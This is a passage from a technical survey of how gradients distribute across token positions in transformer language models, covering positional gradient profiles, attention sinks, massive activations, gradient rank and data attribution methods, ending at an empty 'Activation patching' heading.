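Pretraining raised the ratio between the highest and lowest points of Qwen2's profile from about 100 to about 1,000. It also widened the peak at the end to cover the last 10 to 15% of the tokens and produced sharp spikes elsewhere. When 300-token excerpts from different documents were joined without separators, the trained model had spikes at the joins and the untrained model had none, so the trained model's profile also reflects the content of the text.

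The valley is still there after training, which the paper interprets as a sign that ordinary training doesn't overcome the architecture's initial bias. But the valley became ten times deeper, and training might have produced it from any starting point, because nearby words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. Comparing one model before and after training can't show which explanation is right.

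Another problem is that the experiment measures the gradient of the summed scores of all vocabulary tokens at the last position, rather than the gradient of a loss. Raising every score by the same amount changes this sum but leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This hardly matters in an untrained model, since the theory predicts the same profile for any combination of scores. In a trained model, the profile could be different for a loss, and the ratio of 1,000 may not apply.

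### Measurements in larger models

Herasimchyk and colleagues measured something closer to a loss in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each prompt they took the token $y$ that the model considered most likely and computed

$$g_j=\big\|\nabla_{e_j}P(y\mid x)\big\|,$$

the size of the gradient of its probability with respect to the embedding at position $j$. The loss on that token is $\ell=-\log P$, so $\nabla P=-P\,\nabla\ell$. The factor $P$ is the same at every position, and for a single prompt the two gradients therefore have the same profile. The averages over prompts can differ, because the researchers averaged the raw sizes before normalising them. Compared with an average of loss gradients, theirs gives less weight to prompts on which the model was unsure.

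To predict these profiles, they multiplied the matrices $R^{(t)}$ of all layers. They calculated each $\lambda_t$ from the sizes of the residual stream and the attention output, without gradients. For the five models with ALiBi, they removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the distance penalty. They couldn't do this for the five models with RoPE, because a rotation has no effect on queries and keys that are zero. For the RoPE models, they used attention contributions averaged over the corpus instead, so the ALiBi models are the stricter test.

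The table gives the mean Wasserstein distance between predicted and measured profiles, as a fraction of prompt length, for 256-token prompts. The gradient results cover three collections of text, and the blank-out results cover one.

| Measured profile | Attention only ($\lambda_t=1$) | Fixed mixing ($\lambda_t=1/2$) | Measured $\lambda_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Token blank-out | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

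The improvement from 0.62 to 0.09 looks large partly because the attention-only prediction is so bad. It puts nearly all the gradient on the first token, so its distance from the measured profile is roughly the average position of the measured gradient, a little past the middle of the prompt. A flat profile would be between 0.12 and 0.26 away from any profile with that average. The theory with measured mixing also does better than a flat profile, but by a much smaller margin.

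The distance between the predicted and measured profiles varied between models. On web texts from FineWeb-Edu, it was 0.02 for MPT-30B and 0.15 for the smaller MPT-7B, although both use ALiBi. At 2,048 tokens, the measured profiles still had peaks at both ends, but the peak heights differed between models, and the distance from the prediction ranged from 0.04 to 0.16.

The blank-out test checks whether the gradient profile also matches the effect of larger changes. It sets one token's embedding to zero, leaves the others in place, and records how much the score of the originally predicted token changes. The resulting profile differed from the gradient profile by only 0.06 on average. Gradients therefore seem to be a good substitute for removing tokens when measuring which parts of a prompt matter on average. The two methods may still disagree about individual tokens, because both profiles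 are averages over 1,000 prompts, and errors on single prompts can cancel.

The researchers also changed the mixing directly by multiplying the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2. They predicted how the gradient on the first and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Weaker attention moved gradient from the beginning of the prompt towards the end. The effects were mostly smaller than predicted. In BLOOM-7B1, for example, scaling attention by 0.8 lowered the first 26 positions' share of the gradient by 0.74 percentage points instead of the predicted 1.21. One likely reason is that the prediction keeps the attention patterns fixed, while in the real model they respond to the scaling.

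### How the profile changes from layer to layer

All these profiles describe the gradient at the input embeddings. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured a profile at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They used layer conductance, a signed measure related to gradient times value. To compute it, they moved the input gradually from zero embeddings to the real ones and, for each hidden state, added up the gradient of the predicted token's score times the change in that state. To separate the effect of position from that of the words, they slid a ten-word window along each text, so that every word appeared once at each of the ten positions.

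In early layers, the last two positions had about 30 to 40% of the total, compared with the 20% they would have if it were spread evenly across positions. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer the last position had nearly all of the total. The first two positions had more than 25% in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but much less in Phi-2, and their share fell in later layers.

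Much of the rise in gradient towards the end of the text follows from the architecture, because the gradient starts at the last position and can spread to earlier positions at each layer on the way down. In the uniform-attention model with $\alpha=1/2$, "for" has all of the gradient at the top, 0.625 of it one layer down and 0.391 two layers down. A strong concentration of gradient on recent positions in late layers therefore doesn't mean that the model makes no use of the earlier text, whose content may already have moved to the last position.

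The profiles hardly changed when Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words of a text, with correlations above 0.99. They conclude that the profiles come from the model and not from the meaning of the text. But such high correlations are easy to reach with only ten positions and one tall peak. Function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share of their importance at recent positions, while nouns, verbs and other content words had more of theirs at the start of the window. With windows of 50 words, a dip appeared in the middle of the profiles.

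### Whether middle positions learn more slowly

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* also argues that, during training, each position has an effective learning rate proportional to its influence, so positions in the middle "update factorially more slowly than the extremes". But all positions share the same weights, so a change learned from the end of one text applies to the middle of the next. Models such as GPT-2 are a partial exception, because they learn a separate vector for each position.

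The argument also applies the gradient profile of a single token's loss to training, which sums the losses at all positions. In a text of 2,048 tokens, position 1,000 is in the middle for the last loss, but it is the last position for its own loss and a recent one for the losses soon after it. When the losses were summed in the four-word example, the last position, not the middle, received the smallest total gradient.

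A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. If the loss at position 2,048 sends little gradient to position 1,000, the weights get only a weak training signal to use information from that far back. It is unclear how much this slows learning, because a model may learn to look something up over short distances and then apply the same weights over longer ones.

The paper doesn't measure learning speed by position, but it tracks the profile during 100 steps of training a new Qwen2-0.5B on 50 documents. The valley deepened relative to the last position. Slow learning in the middle would explain this, but so would the model learning to use nearby words first. The optimiser, AdamW, also divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small update.

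### Poor retrieval from the middle of a context

Language models often answer questions less accurately when the relevant passage is in the middle of a long prompt, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open whether their U-shaped gradient profile explains this pattern. It may not, because the profile describes ordinary text, in which the next word seldom depends on a particular passage far back. A model could have a low average gradient in the middle and still respond strongly to a passage there when the answer depends on it.

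Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task. Each input had eight labelled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. When the matching item was equally likely to be at any position during training, the networks favoured earlier items, and more so with more layers. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data placed the matching item at the beginning or the end, and only in networks with a position encoding. Data that favoured just the first, middle or last item didn't produce the U shape.

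In these networks, a U-shape in accuracy depended on what the training data rewarded. The networks were far smaller than a language model, and the theory they tested has no residual connections, so the architecture alone was less likely to produce a peak at the end. A more direct test would place the same fact at different points in a long prompt and compare the gradient at that fact between cases where a full-sized model answers correctly and cases where it fails.

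## Why the first token collects so much gradient

Even with uniform attention, the beginning of a text gets more gradient than the middle. Trained models add a stronger effect at a single token, usually the first. Many heads attend heavily to that token regardless of its content, and the attention weights scale the gradient that flows back through the values.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. Researchers often count a head as having a sink at a token if the token's average attention weight exceeds 0.3. By this measure, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) found a first-token sink in 93% of Llama-2-7B's heads and 82% of Qwen2-7B's on passages without the special token that often marks the beginning of a text. Mistral-7B-v0.3 had sinks in 98% of its heads with that token and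 in only 3% without it.

A common explanation starts from the softmax. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is useful. If it attends to a token with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues confirmed in their own models that the value vectors at sinks are unusually short, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also reports that the entries of these vectors vary much less than those of other tokens.

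### From attention sink to gradient sink

An attention sink collects value gradient from almost every later loss, which can make it a gradient sink. Chen and colleagues measure the strength of this effect in each layer with the ratio

$$R=\frac{\|\nabla_{\tilde h_0}\mathcal L\|}{\frac1{31}\sum_{t=1}^{31}\|\nabla_{\tilde h_t}\mathcal L\|},$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is the normalised hidden state that the attention layer reads at position $t$, the first token is position 0, and $\mathcal L$ is the training loss. The ratio compares the first token with the 31 tokens after it.

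The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B on 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, made by packing documents together. They also included models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters trained for the study. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100.

Most of the excess comes through the value path. The key gradient had a clear peak at the first token, but the value gradient there was several times as large. The query gradients were fairly flat across positions.

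A theorem in the same paper links the value gradient to the attention a token receives. Let $M$ be the sum of the attention weights that the token gets from all positions, and $S$ the sum of their squares. Suppose the gradients arriving at the head's outputs have a common mean $\mu$, deviate from it by at most $\sigma^2$ in mean squared length, and have deviations whose expected dot products are at most $\rho$ in size. Then

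$$M^2\|\mu\|^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\|\nabla_v\mathcal L\|^2\;\le\;M^2\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2S+\rho\,(M^2-S).$$

If 2,048 positions each give the first token half of their attention, $M$ is about 1,024 and $S$ about 512. The value gradient is then 1,024 times as long as one arriving gradient if the arriving gradients are all the same, but only about $\sqrt{512}\approx 23$ times as long if they are unrelated and average to zero. The assumption of a common mean is strong, because different positions predict different tokens, and the lower bound is uninformative if that mean is zero.

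Agreement between gradients also matters across sequences. Chen and colleagues add up the gradients over the batch, as an optimisation step would, before measuring their lengths. If the gradients at the first token point the same way in all 512 sequences while those at other positions are unrelated, the summing alone makes the ratio about 23 times larger than in a single sequence. The ratio describes the combined training signal well but may greatly overstate the imbalance within one text.

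### Massive activations

The first token often has massive activations too, which are a few entries of the hidden state that are far larger than the rest. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports an entry of 17,536 at the first token in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. It is unclear why training produces such large values, because attention and MLP layers read the hidden state after normalisation has removed its overall size.

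Chen and colleagues suggest that massive activations may develop during training because they limit the gradient at the sink. In the backward pass, a larger hidden state receives a smaller gradient through the normalisation. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the largest hidden states shrink the gradient most, but the formula for RMSNorm guarantees that relationship whatever made the hidden states large.

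Their experiment with a modification called V-scale is a better test. It replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v,$$

where $C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector and each head then learns its own. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones shrink, and so does the gradient going back through them. If $\|v\|^2$ is a tenth of $C$, the gradient keeps 26% of its component along $v$ and 9% of the rest. Because sinks have short value vectors, V-scale acts mainly on them.

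In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, and were slightly stronger in several layers, but the first token's hidden state and MLP outputs became much smaller. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the sinks also remained while activations shrank, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text was almost the same, at 22.83 instead of 22.84.

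V-scale also changes the forward pass, so Chen and colleagues trained a backward-only control, which leaves the value vectors unchanged but changes their gradients as V-scale would. Massive activations shrank about as much as they did with V-scale, and substantial attention sinks remained. Changing the gradients during training is therefore enough to suppress massive activations. Whether the size of the gradient is what matters is less certain, because the control trains the model on deliberately incorrect gradients, which could also lead it to learn different value vectors.

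Results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, are difficult to reconcile with a simple version of this account. They trained 7-billion-parameter models under many conditions:

| Change to training | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| No loss on roughly the first 1,000 positions | 13.0% | 38,470 |
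| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 |

Attention sinks became rarer in the second and third rows, but the largest activation grew to three times its usual size in the second row and ten times in the third. If gradient from the sinks set the size of massive activations, the activations should have shrunk. Sun and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so the remaining sinks might still have collected a lot of gradient. That gradient may well contribute to massive activations, but other parts of the training setup seem to influence their size a lot. The last row shows that attention sinks can form without very large activations.

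### Gated attention as a valve

Some recent models, such as Qwen3-Next, multiply every entry of a head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the hidden state at that position. A head with nothing to add can close its gate instead of attending to a sink. Kim and colleagues point out that the gates also act on the way back. If $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the gated output and $\Gamma_t$ the diagonal matrix of gate values at position $t$, the value gradient becomes

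$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,\Gamma_t\,\delta_t .$$

A closed gate blocks the gradient even if the attention weight $a_{ts}$ is large.

Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-410M with and without gates. The gates lowered the first token's average attention from 8.4% to 1.3% and the largest activation, averaged across layers, from 320 to 67. The gradient ratio, which divides the value gradient at the first token by the average over all other positions, fell from 25.4 to 5.7, and from 28.2 to 4.3 in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Defined this way, the ratios aren't directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. They also come from small test sets, with 16 sequences for the 410M figures. Even if Kim and colleagues added up gradients before taking their lengths, agreement between the gradients from 16 sequences could explain only a factor of about four in the ratio.

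Since the gates also reduced attention to the first token, this comparison doesn't show how much their direct scaling of the gradient contributes. To isolate that effect, Kim and colleagues kept a gated model's attention weights and the gradients $\delta_t$ fixed, and recomputed the value gradient at the first token with the gates removed from the formula. Some reduction was to be expected, because the gates multiply the gradient by numbers below 1, but the gradient with gates was far smaller in every layer.

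In another experiment, Kim and colleagues tested the sink apart from the first position. They trained models on documents separated by an end-of-document token, then inserted that token at different places in test texts. The table gives the results for the inserted token.

| Place in the text | Attention received, no gates | Gradient ratio, no gates | Gradient ratio, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
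| Beginning | 0.200 | 41.0 | 10.8 |
| One quarter in | 0.181 | 28.6 | 10.2 |
| Halfway | 0.199 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| Three quarters in | 0.237 | 20.9 | 8.3 |

The inserted token collected a large gradient wherever it was placed, so a token doesn't have to be first to do so. The ratio is lower further into the text, probably because fewer later losses can send gradient back.

### Why heads form sinks

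The gradient account doesn't explain why heads form attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that they are unavoidable in one artificial task, where a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. If a ReLU replaces the softmax, the attention weights no longer have to add up to 1, and a model can solve the task without a sink.

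Some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but not on Wikipedia text. But having nowhere else to put attention may not be the only reason heads use the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave each head a separate learned sink, and some heads kept using the first token.

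Sun and colleagues think sinks let heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. This would explain why removing the losses at early positions, where contexts are short, made sinks rare in their experiments.

None of this explains why the sink is so often the first token. Kiya and colleagues suggest that models recognise the first position because it can attend only to itself, so its attention output never mixes in other tokens' values. When they forced position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's heads with a sink there rose from 0.1% to 74%, and massive activations appeared. The effect was much weaker in Mistral, at 4% and 15%. They didn't retrain the models, so the experiment shows how a trained model picks out a sink but not why it learned to. The result is therefore compatible with the gradient account.

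*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) argues that a large hidden state forms before the sink, because in Llama-2-7B the sink appears in the same early layer where the first token's hidden state suddenly grows. That can't be true of every model, since Sun and colleagues found sinks with much smaller activations. The mechanism seems to vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to the first position's encoding, as processed by the first MLP layer, together with a learned query bias. Giving the first token the second token's position vector cut the average attention it received from 0.56 to 0.02. But many models with sinks have neither these position vectors nor a query bias.

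### What a gradient sink means for one prediction

All these gradient ratios come from losses summed over many positions, so they could be higher or lower for a single-token loss. Suppose that, in one head of the last attention layer, every position in a 2,048-token text gives half its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. For the loss at the last position, the value gradient at the first token is about 2,000 times that at any other token. For the summed loss over all positions, assuming each position's loss has the same gradient, the first token gets only about 400 times the average of the next 31, because those tokens also get a lot of gradient from early predictions.

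How much gradient a single prediction sends to the first token depends on where the heads attend for that prediction. If the heads at "for" in "Lionel Messi plays for" attend mostly to "Messi", the loss there may send little gradient to "Lionel", even though the model has a strong gradient sink on average. Herasimchyk and colleagues also measured a second peak at the end of the text, so the first token can have a far larger gradient than its neighbours without having the largest overall.

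A large gradient at a sink is also a poor measure of how much the sink's content contributes. In the earlier three-token example, position 1 acted as a sink. It had the largest value gradient, but its value was zero, so it added nothing to the head's output. Masking it still had the largest effect, because the attention it had received moved to the other positions.

Comparing two prompts can hide the sink completely. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at an activation by the difference between that activation's values on the two prompts. "Lionel Messi plays for" and "Lionel Richie plays for" have the same first token, so with a causal mask, that token's activations are identical in every layer. The difference is zero, and so is the estimated effect, however large the gradient. The estimate is correct, since swapping identical activations changes nothing, but it doesn't mean that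 the model would work as well without the first token. The same happens with any pair of prompts if the tokenizer starts every prompt with the same special token.

If the first tokens differ, the estimate is usually no longer exactly zero. It may still be small in the middle layers, where Sun and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations all have almost the same hidden state after normalisation. But the gradient there can be large enough to turn a small difference into a noticeable score.

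## How the positions add up in the gradient of the weights

Every position uses the same weights, so the gradient of a weight matrix is the sum of contributions from all positions, and it may not be possible to tell from the total which positions they came from.

### One outer product per position

For a layer that computes $z_i=x_iW$ at each position, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^\top\delta_i ,$$

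where $x_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$ and $\delta_i$ the error vector at its output. In each term, every row is a multiple of $\delta_i$ and every column a multiple of $x_i$, so the term has rank one.

Suppose only "Messi" and "for" get any gradient. Let their inputs be (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and their error vectors (1, 0, −1) and (0, 2, 1). The two terms add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&2&1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&2&-1\\0&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

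A matrix of this shape can have rank 3, but here the second row is twice the first plus the third, so the rank is 2.

The sum of the terms can be shorter than their individual lengths added together. In the example, each term has a length of about 3.2, but their sum has a length of only 4. The dot product of two terms is $(x_i\cdot x_j)(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)$, which here is 2 × (−1) = −2, so the terms partly cancel. Liu and colleagues use this identity in dattri-LLM to compare the gradients of two texts. A position with a large term can therefore add little to the total if the terms from other positions point the other way.

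### The rank of the gradient

Katz and colleagues prove that a prompt of $n$ tokens gives a gradient matrix of rank at most $n$. When the loss is on a single token, the last MLP layer's gradient has rank one, because the error vectors at all earlier positions are zero in that layer.

They tested this on GPT-2 models and Llama2-7B with 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with false answers. For each prompt, they ran one backward pass from the loss on the false answer. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time. In the other cases, it was one or two lower.

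This close match means that the vectors at different positions are almost always linearly independent, as expected for a few vectors with a thousand or more entries. Some tokens can still matter much more than others, since one term can make up nearly all of a matrix of rank six.

The gradient's low rank saves memory. In GPT2-medium, "Lionel Messi plays for" is six tokens, and each MLP matrix has about 4.2 million entries. The six pairs of inputs and error vectors take only 30,720 numbers. By a formula from Liu and colleagues, storing the pairs takes less space than storing the full matrix for texts of up to 819 tokens.

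In ordinary training the bound is much less useful. It is the number of tokens in the whole batch, which is often larger than the number of rows or columns in the matrix, and the last MLP layer gets a term from every position that has its own loss. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can raise the rank of the update.

### Where the error vectors are large

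Katz and colleagues also mapped the average length of the error vectors in GPT2-xl by layer and by part of the prompt. Most were close to zero. The large ones were at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. (An appendix puts the second peak nearer the middle.)

For example, the table gives the error vectors at the output of layer 14's MLP in GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers, when the target after "Lionel Messi plays for" is "Paris". To interpret each vector, Katz and colleagues multiplied it by the decoding matrix, a technique known as the logit lens. The last column lists the tokens with the lowest scores. A training step would promote these tokens because it subtracts the error vector.

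| Token | Length of error vector | Tokens with the lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.029 | Paris, Paris, ienne |
| ion | 0.035 | France, ée, É |
| el | 0.067 | Libyan, Libya, France |
| Messi | 0.165 | vu, igmat, tain |
| plays | 0.026 | Paris, hotels, Merit |
| for | 0.165 | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen |

The first token has one of the shortest error vectors, so the gradient sinks found with summed losses don't necessarily appear in the gradient of the loss on one token, at least at this point in the network. A very large hidden state at the first token could also explain its short error vector.

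### Imprint and shift

Katz and colleagues call the effect of a training step on an MLP layer "imprint and shift". The imprint is the multiple of the input $x_i$ that the step adds to each neuron's column of incoming weights in the first matrix. When the same input comes again, each neuron's activation rises or falls depending on the sign of its entry in the error vector.

Each neuron also has a row of outgoing weights in the second matrix, and the step subtracts a multiple of the error vector $\delta_i$ from that row. If $a_i$ is the input to the second matrix and nothing else changes, the layer's output for the same input shifts by $-\eta\|a_i\|^2\delta_i$.

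The shift often moves the output towards the target's embedding. At the last position, the residual path carries down the gradient from the final hidden state. The target's embedding has a large negative weight in this gradient, so subtracting the gradient adds the embedding. In Llama2-7B, the error vectors at "for" also gave high scores to "Barcelona", the model's original answer, so the step would remove the embedding for "Barcelona" while adding the one for "Paris".

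The resemblance is weaker at other positions. In the table, the error vector at "Messi" is as long as the one at "for", but its lowest-scoring tokens are unrelated to Paris. This is probably because all of its gradient has passed through at least one attention layer, whose matrices change its direction. Across their 100 prompts, however, Katz and colleagues found that error vectors at earlier positions usually ranked the target among the least likely tokens. They caution that the logit lens may not suit early layers, which might represent tokens differently.

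Their proof considers each position's own term, but the weights are shared, so the terms also affect one another's positions. After one step, the output of a linear layer at position $i$ changes by

$$-\eta\sum_j (x_i\cdot x_j)\,\delta_j .$$

In the two-position example, the output at "for" changes by $-\eta(2\delta_{\text{Messi}}+2\delta_{\text{for}})$. The error vector from "Messi" contributes as much to this change as the one from "for", because the two inputs overlap. The update would also change the outputs for any other text that produces similar inputs.

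The account also covers only one backward pass on one prompt with plain gradient descent, whereas fine-tuning usually takes many steps on many prompts. The theory leaves out normalisation, and the analysis doesn't cover the attention weights.

### The attention weights

*Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) extends the rule for the MLP matrices to the query, key, value and output matrices. The gradient of each matrix is a sum of outer products, one per position.

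Their formulas imply that rank doesn't always count the positions involved. In the last attention layer, the loss at "for" gives one head's values gradients $a_ig$ that differ only in the attention weight $a_i$. The head's value matrix therefore gets the gradient

$$\sum_i x_i^\top(a_i g)=\Big(\sum_i a_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top} g ,$$

which has rank one however many positions the head attends to. The key matrix also gets a gradient of rank one if the model doesn't rotate its keys by position, because every key's gradient is then a multiple of the query at "for".

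Katz and Wolf call the matrix of gradients on the attention scores "Reversed Attention". They gave GPT2-small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of" with "tomato" as the target. In one head, the first token received the most attention, but the score gradient was largest for attention from "of" to "tomato", which a training step would strengthen.

The map looks sparse partly because the loss is on a single token. In the last attention layer, only the row for the final token can be nonzero. In the layers just below it, gradient can reach the other rows only through the few attention layers above. Katz and Wolf chose this head because its score gradient was the second largest in the model, so its clear pattern may not be typical.

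### Whether newer models have the same map

*Causal Path Alignment* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) found two similar peaks in GPT2-xl and the newer Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over 100 factual edits. One was at the last token of the subject and the other at the last token of the relation, such as "of" in "Lionel Messi is a citizen of". If the prompt ends there, the second peak is at the position from which the model makes its prediction, where a large gradient is expected.

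The experiment isn't an exact repetition, because the researchers optimised a replacement for one MLP output at the subject, measured gradients only in the layers above it, and included a penalty in the loss for changing the model's other predictions. But the agreement suggests that the two peaks are not peculiar to GPT-2, at least for short factual prompts.

In a long prompt, a few tokens can hold most of the gradient. Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, fine-tuned Gemma-4-12B to locate liver lesions in CT scans, using prompts of 2,400 to 3,600 tokens that were mostly image patches. The loss covered a whole answer instead of one token. On the prompt with the largest gradient, a single image token held 54% of the squared length of the gradient arriving at layer 11, and ten tokens held 91%. The top token was a dark patch near the image border, away from the lesion. On the other four prompts,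 the top token held between 7% and 24%, and on two of those prompts it was a blank patch with more than 100 identical copies.

Much of this gradient came through the MLPs of layers 19 to 21 at the image tokens. Setting their outputs to zero there raised the original model's loss only from 0.653 to 0.697. Doing the same at the text tokens raised it to 1.331. So the large gradient didn't mean that these MLP outputs contributed much to the answers.

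The gradient was also very sensitive to small errors. When Lee multiplied the entries of the hidden states by random factors that differed from 1 by about 0.01%, only 3 of 10 gradients in the lowest quarter of the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the original. The number format bf16, which is common in fine-tuning, changes the hidden states by roughly 1%. In the lower layers, gradients computed in bf16 were nearly perpendicular to those computed in the more precise fp32. The problem was much milder for short text prompts and for Qwen3.8-27B. Lee compared the directions of weight gradients, and a map of their sizes might be more stable. Still, it would be unwise to trust such a map for the lower layers of a long prompt without checking the precision.

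### When several losses share a position

When losses are summed, the error vector at a position is the sum of the gradient from its own prediction and the cross-position gradient from later losses, and the two can cancel. In the two-position example, the loss at "for" gives "Messi" an error vector of (1, 0, −1). If the loss at "Messi" gave it (−1, 0, 1), the term for "Messi" in the weight gradient would be zero, although both losses depend on the computation there. A small term can therefore mean either that no loss depends much on the position or that several do and their gradients mostly cancel.

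Each term in the gradient of the decoding matrix belongs to one position and one loss, so this ambiguity doesn't arise there. The same is true of the last MLP layer.

### Credit for single training tokens

The ambiguity matters when researchers trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. An influence function estimates how adding a training text would change some measurement $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* splits this estimate by position. If $r_t$ is the outer product for position $t$, flattened into a vector, its score is

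$$\tau_t=-\nabla f^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r_t ,$$

where $G$ approximates the curvature of the loss and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the inverse stable. The paper applies this to the MLP weights of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The scores were useful for finding the relevant part of a text, but the signs for individual tokens were hard to interpret.

The paper also tests two alternatives that more closely match the idea of removing a token. Output influence measures the effect of giving more weight to the loss on one token. Input influence measures the effect of scaling one token's embedding. For the prompt "Water is composed of" and the answer "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential training text contained almost the same sentence. Input influence was highest at "water" and output influence at "hydrogen".

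The original score adds up the effects of all later losses on the computation at one position, while output influence groups the same terms by loss, adding up one loss's effects at all positions. Output influence is therefore better for finding which prediction taught the model something. It also takes little computation, because one can move the weights slightly in the direction that favours the answer and measure how much each training token's log-probability changes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a related score, the absolute difference in a token's log-probability between updated versions of a model.

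More recent work suggests that summing over all positions can obscure the useful ones. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. They found that poor attribution results came from averaging over a document, which obscured the few tokens that stated the fact, and from the cross-entropy loss, which gave little gradient to tokens the model already predicted well.

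To correct the second problem, they replaced the loss $-\log p$ with the negative log-odds $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients for a token are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The factor $1-p$ makes sense for training, since the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts well. But it is a drawback when we want to find where the model learned a fact.

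The table gives results for a method that scores each document by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. It shows the share of the 50 correct documents that the method ranked in its top 50.

| Loss | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

This approach has an advantage on the benchmark because an invented rule, such as a function that always returns the same value, depends on very few tokens, whereas influence on style or topic may be spread across a whole text. Searching for shared keywords, which uses no gradients, also worked well on these documents. But changing the loss also improved the results of three methods by up to 4.9 times on FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that the team didn't design.

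*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports a similar loss of information in reinforcement learning. The gradient at the token that triggered a learned behaviour had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a direction representing that behaviour, in all three training runs. This direction was no longer visible in the gradient of the whole response.

### What the sum contains early in training

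Adding up the gradients from all positions obscures what each token contributed, but strengthens whatever many positions have in common. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) work out how this sum shapes the weights at the start of training. They analyse a model with attention layers but no MLP layers, and average the loss over all positions and texts.

The output matrix is the simplest case. If all weights start at zero, the model gives each of the $|V|$ tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The input to the output matrix at each position is a vector with a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere. Each outer product then records one pair of neighbouring tokens, and after one step the entry for token $a$ followed by token $b$ is the learning rate times

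$$P(a)\,P(b\mid a)-\frac{P(a)}{|V|} .$$

The summed gradient is therefore a table of how often each token follows another, compared with chance. In children's stories, for example, it links "red" to "truck".

The value matrices get no gradient until the output matrix is nonzero, so they start to change in the second step. They combine the table of neighbouring tokens with another statistic, which records the words that tend to come anywhere before a given word. This statistic links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". The attention scores start to change only in the third step, because moving attention between positions has no effect while all the values are zero.

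Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on the stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. After 30 passes through the data, every weight matrix still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with its predicted form. After 100 passes, the similarities were above 0.7, and the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for random guessing, to 5.35. Their theorem covers only about the first five steps for texts of 200 tokens and the smaller of the two learning rates they used.

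For Pythia-1.4B, which has MLP layers and many attention heads, only the token similarities that the weights produce could be compared with the predictions, not the weights themselves. These similarities matched the predictions closely early in training and later diverged from them, starting in the lower layers.

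## Attribution patching: estimating the effect of every component at every position

The gradient of a weight matrix sums contributions from all positions, so researchers who want to know which components produced a prediction, and at which positions, work with activations, which have a separate gradient at each position. They can measure an activation's effect directly by changing it and seeing how the prediction changes. Attribution patching estimates the results of all such experiments from one backward pass.

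### Activation patching

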